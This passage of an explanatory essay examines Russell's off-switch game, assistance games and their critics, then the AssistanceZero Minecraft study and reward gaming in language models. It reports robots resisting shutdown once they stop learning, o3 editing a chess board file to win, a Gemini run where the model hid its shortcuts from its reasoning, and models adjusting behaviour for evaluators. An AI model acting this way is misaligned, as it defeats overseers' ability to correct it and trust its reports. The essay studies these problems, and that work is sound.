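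In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that the original analysis of erring humans assumes this choice rule and a bell-curve belief about *U*, which they consider unrealistic. Their objection doesn't affect the result for a rational human, which holds for any belief about *U*.

Sometimes the robot should refuse to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But the same reasoning would lead a robot to overrule a competent adult it wrongly judged unreliable, so the robot's safety depends on a roughly accurate estimate of human error.

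Designers also cannot guarantee deference by making the robot extremely uncertain. The paper finds that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but excess uncertainty makes it ineffective, increasingly so as the number of actions it has to choose among grows. The game is also limited by its assumption that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about *U* in some other way, the authors note, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

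### Three principles

*Human Compatible* appeared in October 2019, eight months after the anthology. In it, Russell argues that the standard model of fixed objectives takes a reasonable definition of intelligence in people, acting in ways likely to achieve one's own objectives, and wrongly applies it to machines. He would have machines act in ways likely to achieve our objectives. In place of F, he gives three principles:

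1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell offers the principles as guidance for researchers, not as laws for machines to follow. The objective and the uncertainty together make up the chapter's F. The third principle turns the chapter's remark that human choices are evidence of human preferences into a requirement. Russell also specifies that the machine should value its own existence only as a means of helping people.

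Russell had already listed three principles in the earlier essay. He returned to the argument in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), which presents the proposal as a new model for the whole field. The standard model becomes a special case, suitable only when people can specify the objective completely and correctly. The main idea is the same in all four works, though the wording changes.

| Work | What the machine should satisfy | Evidence |
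|---|---|---|
| *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | Human values | The choices people make |
| *The Purpose Put into the Machine* | Preferences over future lives | All human choices ever made |
| *Human Compatible* | Preferences over future lives | Human behaviour |
| *If We Succeed* | Preferences over gambles on complete futures | Behaviour, including commands, inaction and social structures |

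Russell replaced "values" with "preferences" because people kept asking whose values he meant to install. He wants the machine to predict what each person would prefer without adopting them as its own preferences. A robot in a vegetarian household should learn not to cook meat there, but could still cook it for the neighbours.

His claims about certainty also changed. In the earlier essay he wrote that the machine "may never" become completely certain of what people want, and in the chapter that it "will never" do so. In *Human Compatible* he accepts that it might become certain, and that it could be certain of something false if its initial beliefs ruled out the truth.

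The book also explains how such a machine should handle an order. Under the standard model, "fetch me a cup of coffee" becomes a goal, and a robot at a desert gas station with no coffee might travel two hundred miles to get some. Russell says the robot should treat the order as evidence that Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, other things being equal, and that she expects to find some nearby at a reasonable price. If the nearest cup is two hundred miles away, the robot should tell her.

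This lets Russell address the problem of variables missing from the objective. A robot that doesn't know how people feel about the colour of the sky can still fetch coffee safely if it leaves the sky alone. In the slides, Russell argues that leaving things alone is usually sensible, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. But the rule helps little when every option changes something. Coffee costs money, so the robot needs some idea of how much Harriet would pay.

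The slides also give an example closer to the AI of the time. Designers of image classifiers typically treated all errors as equally bad, and a classifier built this way might label a person as a gorilla. Russell suggests a classifier that is uncertain how bad each error would be, so that it labels an image when the risk is low, outputs "don't know" otherwise, and requests human guidance.

Others had proposed forbidding the dangerous behaviour. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested giving the robot the goal of fetching coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell replies that the robot could obey and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such prohibitions to tax law, in which people with a strong enough incentive keep finding loopholes.

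### Irrational, conflicting and malicious preferences

No real person is both rational and alone with a machine, as Harriet is with Robby. The chapter covers this in a paragraph, and *Human Compatible* gives it a whole chapter. One difficulty is that people's actions don't always reveal what they want. When two people play chess, one usually loses, but a machine that assumed they were rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Russell's solution is to give machines much better models of how people think. *If We Succeed* adds that people organize their lives into goals and subgoals. A machine that sees someone typing has to work out that they are writing an introduction, as part of an essay, before it can tell what they want.

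Conflicts between people are harder, because knowing everyone's preferences perfectly would not resolve them. Russell imagines a robot, Robby, that is loyal only to its owner, Harriet. She has booked a meeting with the secretary-general on the night of her anniversary dinner, so Robby arranges a malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet legally liable wouldn't prevent this, since Robby would then take care not to get caught. But a robot that weighed everybody's interests equally might leave Harriet without dinner to help people in Somalia who needed help more, and nobody would buy such a robot. Russell suggests that robots will need some loyalty to their owners, perhaps depending on what the owners paid, but doesn't say how much loyalty.

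Russell draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that under fairly weak assumptions a machine acting for a group should maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs. When beliefs differ, people can agree on a plan because they expect different outcomes. For example, Alice is sure it will rain and wants to go to the movies, while Bob is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both will agree to go to the movies if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, since each expects to get their own choice. The odd result is that whoever predicts better in effect gets more weight over time.

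Some people also want others to suffer. Russell represents Alice's utility as her own well-being plus *C* times Bob's, where a negative *C* means that Bob's misfortune pleases her. If Bob cares only about himself, a robot that adds up their utilities gives his well-being a weight of 1 + *C*. If Alice is mildly malicious, with *C* = −0.1, Bob's weight falls only to 0.9. But eleven such people would bring it down to −0.1, and the robot would try to make him worse off.

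Russell follows Harsanyi in proposing that machines ignore such preferences. The trouble is that envy and pride have the same mathematical form. If Alice values being better off than Bob, with *w* standing for well-being and *k* for the strength of her pride, her utility is

*w*(Alice) + *k*[*w*(Alice) − *w*(Bob)] = (1 + *k*)*w*(Alice) − *k* × *w*(Bob)

so Bob's well-being counts against hers just as it would if she were a sadist. Pride and envy are far more common than sadism, and Russell admits that removing them from the calculation may be difficult. The proposal also sits awkwardly with his principles. He writes that AI researchers should not decide what people's preferences ought to be, but here he would have designers put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales". They would be putting part of the purpose in by hand, and would need to get that part right.

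Preferences also change. The earlier essay says that a machine gains nothing by making people easier to please if it has to satisfy their original preferences. But no one wants a machine to hold them forever to what they wanted as a child. Writing in 2022, Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and leaves the question open.

### What the proofs cover

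George Dyson, a historian of technology whose essay *The Third Law* follows Russell's in the anthology, denies that AI can be proved good. He argues that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. People can still build what they do not understand, so he concludes that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that our relationship with true AI will be a matter of "faith, not proof". He expects control to pass to analog systems, which have no program for anyone to inspect.

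Dyson asserts this law without arguing for it, and the off-switch theorem does not require anyone to understand how a robot thinks. It shows that any robot that maximizes the person's expected utility, and is unsure whether its plan is good, will prefer to wait for a rational person's decision, however complicated the robot's reasoning is. But to apply the theorem to a real machine, somebody has to establish that the machine maximizes that utility, and Dyson's objection is a serious one for that step. Russell partly agrees. He rules out building superintelligent AI by copying brains or simulating evolution, because those methods guarantee that people won't understand the result.

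In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls "provably beneficial" an "aspiration rather than a promise". He hopes for a theorem showing that a machine with a certain design will, with very high probability, do nearly as much good for people as any machine with the same computing power could. The theorem would have to hold however intelligent the machine's components became. Russell says researchers are a long way from proving anything like it for really intelligent machines.

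Any such theorem would be only as reliable as its assumptions. Russell compares the rational human in his games to the perfectly rigid beam in an engineer's calculations, and suspects that the rational human is the less accurate approximation. Proofs have fallen short in digital security, where attackers have got around provably secure systems by listening to the keyboard. Similarly, a program that provably cannot rewrite its own code might still persuade a person to do it.

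Russell's summaries are sometimes less careful. In *If We Succeed*, he lists as a basic result that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a nonnegative incentive to let people switch it off, but he leaves out the condition that the person choose well enough. In the hotel example, the incentive turns negative once Harriet errs more than about 31 percent of the time, even though Robby is as uncertain as before.

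It is also unclear what it means for a real machine to have a purpose. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, but when AlphaGo calculates that it cannot force a win, it chooses moves more or less at random and doesn't set traps for its opponent. The proofs in this section all start from "suppose that robot R has purpose P." Russell concludes that this starting point can build intuition but cannot lead to theorems about real machines.

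Even a complete theorem would cover only the machines built to satisfy it. Russell is more hopeful about getting companies to agree on safe designs than about enforcing them. Companies have a reason to agree, since one robot that cooked the family cat could ruin the whole industry. But he compares stopping someone from deliberately deploying an unsafe system to fighting malware, and the record there gives him little reason for optimism.

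## Objections to the remedy and evidence from trained models, up to 2026

Russell's remedy relies on the result that a machine uncertain about a person's preferences gains by letting a rational person switch it off. Most critics accept the proof but doubt that a real machine's beliefs would be good enough for it to apply. Some also doubt that preferences are the right target.

### Mistakes the robot doesn't know about

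Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that must choose between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action brings either a gain of 2 or a loss of 50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot rates the risky action higher whatever θ is, so no order from the human changes its choice.

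A faulty robot meets θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

and the human would do better without the robot.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot rejects it for the same reason. If engineers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But the faulty robot will take any route it can find on which nobody can give the command. Engineers might instead reward the robot for shutting down, but Carey shows that a large reward leads working robots to switch themselves off too. A reward equal to what the robot expected to gain works only until the robot finds some small advantage in avoiding the button, such as another use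 for the button's parts.

The obvious reply is that the robot should doubt its own formula. Suppose the faulty robot allowed some chance that its sign was wrong, and the human gave one wrong order in every 200. An order to take the safe action would be very unlikely if the robot's formula were right. With Carey's numbers, the robot would obey as long as it put the chance of a sign error above about 0.5 percent.

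That is a very small amount of doubt, but here the designer knows which error to allow for. Carey answers that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so engineers would use approximations, which would also have to be free of mistakes. He would rather have safety depend on one small, verified module. The theorem is sound, but it depends on the designers' other assumptions, and an off switch is meant for cases where those assumptions have failed.

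The philosopher Sven Neth raises two more doubts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). First, a machine might not value learning. Free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that maximizes expected utility and expects to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, but engineers may build machines that reason differently. Second, a machine that does value learning might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. Wängberg and colleagues worked out what a robot that maximizes expected utility will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Its choice depends on only five statistics, though a designer would have to know them for a real person.

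### A robot that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the machine's uncertainty about human preferences runs out, a problem he calls "fully updated deference." Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

A robot that is uncertain what people want still has a reason to resist being switched off if it foresees that it could learn what they want. Suppose it thinks people want either red paper clips or yellow staples, with equal probability, and somebody reaches for its off switch. If it guesses, it can expect half the achievable value, so it does better to let people take over if they would achieve more than half. With a million possibilities instead of two, a guess is worth almost nothing, and deferring looks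 far better than guessing. But the robot can also prevent the shutdown, keep studying people until it knows which they want, and then act.

The hotel example from the off-switch game shows when this option is better than waiting for Harriet. Waiting was worth 18 − 26*e* if she errs with probability *e*. Suppose Robby could block the switch and find out the booking's true value by itself, but doing so reduced the value of the outcome by *k*. That is worth 18 − *k*, so Robby bypasses Harriet whenever *k* is less than 26*e*. This never happens if she never errs, but at *e* = 0.1 Robby would bypass her for any *k* below 2.6.

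But if Robby has learned the right value, Harriet also gains from this. The danger is a robot that finishes learning with the wrong value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a person switching the robot off from a lightning strike, which also stops the robot but gives it no information about its plan. A robot that expects to learn nothing more from people would treat being switched off by a person much like a lightning strike.

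Russell replied that a robot could become certain of a very bad objective only if its designers had initially given the true one a probability of zero. He would start with weak assumptions and let the robot converge gradually, asking permission along the way. He argued that it should ask even before continuing to observe, unless doing so is guaranteed to be harmless, since it might be using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. If its final objective were 0.1 percent off, he added, people might still get 99.9 percent of the achievable value, far more than they would manage unaided.

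Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop deferring once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to state to end up far from human values, and the robot would then resist anyone who tried to correct the rule.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much Russell had gained by replacing a list of values with a method for learning them. Russell compared the change to writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct, instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that the right method is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but denied that this makes the robot any easier to shut down if the method is wrong.

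I think Astral Codex Ten is right that the main question is whether a robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell assumes that the robot starts by assigning some probability to the truth, which is a modest mathematical assumption but a strong claim about a program that somebody has to write. Carey's sign error is a small example of how that assumption could fail.

### What behaviour can reveal

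Whether a robot could learn the right preferences from behaviour is a separate problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Russell's losing chess player may have wanted to win and played badly, wanted to lose and chose her moves well, or wanted nothing and moved the pieces out of habit. All three accounts can fit every move she made.

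Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't work out what a person wants by picking the simplest account of their behavior, because some absurd accounts are about as simple as any can be. Given a full description of what someone does, it takes one more line to add that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly that. An account that includes the person's real wishes and biases takes longer to write.

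People work out one another's wishes by assuming that others are roughly like themselves. Russell's call for better models of how people think is in effect a plan to give machines similar assumptions, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. But the theorem does mean that the assumptions cannot come from behaviour alone, which is awkward for Russell's third principle. Designers would have to supply some of them and get them right.

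A rational person's actions may not reveal her goal either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on how sure a robot can become when the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose Harriet's only sensible first step in making bread is to take the flour, while for a cake she could equally well start with flour or eggs. Robby initially considers bread and cake equally likely, then sees her take the flour. The probability of bread rises only to 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds, however rational she is. The paper's solution is for the human to choose actions partly for what they convey, as Harriet does in the paper-clip game. If she always took the eggs first when making a cake, Robby could infer from her taking the flour that she was making bread.

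Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to making human preferences the target of alignment. They deny that preferences are basic, either as a description of what people value or as a standard for what machines should do. They would instead align an AI system with norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system can satisfy them by changing what people come to want. Russell can reply that preferences, as he defines them, cover whole future lives, and that someone can prefer a life without such manipulation. But this doesn't settle which preferences count when people's preferences change for ordinary reasons, a question he left open in 2022.

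### An assistance game in Minecraft

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Russell and Anca Dragan, who both worked on the off-switch game, are among the co-authors. A human and an assistant can both place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the human sees the plan of the house. They share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

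PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly but created a small King Midas problem of the kind the project was meant to avoid. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

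AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, then uses these predictions to plan. The researchers compared it with an assistant that predicts the human's actions, as code-completion tools do, and with one further trained to imitate an expert helper. These are the results with a simulated human:

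| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often responded by removing the others.

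The experiment also supports Russell's suspicion that a rational human is a poor approximation of a real one. One simulated human, trained purely to maximize reward, finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. The best simulated humans combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

This is good evidence that a machine can plan usefully while uncertain about a complicated goal, but weaker evidence for the rest of the proposal. The experimenters chose the houses, so they could train the assistant against the right answer, which nobody can do for human preferences in general. The game also has no off switch. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to tune language models with human ratings, because a rater can hardly judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

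Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to extend the method to language models. One model would play a user with a task, the assistant would have to find out what the task was, and another model would judge whether the assistant had succeeded. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, but it would also have a reason to satisfy the judge, whose verdict is only a proxy for success.

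### How far the diagnosis fits language models

Nobody writes a goal into a language model. It first learns to predict text, and developers then tune it to produce answers that score well. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, *r*, so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This resembles the rule for an erring human in the off-switch game. It treats ratings as imperfect evidence of what people want, much as Russell recommends. But developers then freeze *r* and tune the language model to raise it, so *r* becomes a fixed objective and the tuning can exploit any mistake in it. Developers limit the damage by penalizing large departures from the original model and by collecting new ratings, which is roughly what the person does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

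Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that RLHF can reward deception because raters can be fooled, and that training a model to give single answers that raters score highly discourages it from asking what the user meant. In coding and mathematics, developers often replace the raters with automatic tests, which are cheaper but can also miss what people care about.

Russell's diagnosis fits the training process quite well. It fits the finished model less clearly, because a model rewarded for high scores during training does not necessarily have high scores as its goal. It may only have picked up habits that scored well.

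Russell explains differently where a language model's goals might come from. In his 2023 talk *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, he argued that people write with purposes, such as persuading or selling, and that a system trained to imitate their writing may acquire those purposes. Such a system would resemble the household robot that learns to want coffee for itself. On this account, the objective goes wrong without anyone having specified it, whereas Midas specified his wish.

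It is also unclear how to apply the remedy. Astral Codex Ten points out that training by trial and error has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human preferences. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that AlphaZero and its relatives "ARE old-fashioned search-tree players". AssistanceZero is a hybrid of the kind he had in mind, but the leading general-purpose models of 2026 are language models.

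### Models that game the measure

Reward gaming means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36 percent of 123 runs. Unlike AlphaGo, which could only place stones, o3 could edit the file that stored the board. Wiener had warned that a learning machine keeps playing chess only if its builder fixes the rules as constraints. The test encouraged cheating because no honest strategy would work, so the 88 percent figure is weak evidence of how often o3 cheated in ordinary use.

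*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

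The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The developers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but it mentioned them less instead. This also damages the feedback that Wiener thought an operator needs, because developers read a model's reasoning partly to find out when to step in. As for the means of stopping a model, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

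Paul Christiano, who pioneered RLHF and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that part of his worry is that training rewards models for high scores when developers want them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The experiments above support his description of the training problem but don't establish the three-year forecast, which is his judgement.

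They also bear on Pinker's argument that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers meant. Language models now interpret requests far better than the literal-minded machines of the Midas stories. It is unlikely that o3 rewrote the board because it misunderstood what people mean by winning at chess. Understanding the request did not prevent this behavior, as Russell's chessboard argument would predict.

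Pinker's other argument, that engineers test and correct what they build, has held up better. Google found its own mistake, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Christiano also expects better graders and fixes for reward gaming to help for the next few generations of models, though he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But a fall in cheating on tests may overstate the fall in ordinary use, because models can recognize a test. Christiano said in Toronto that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).
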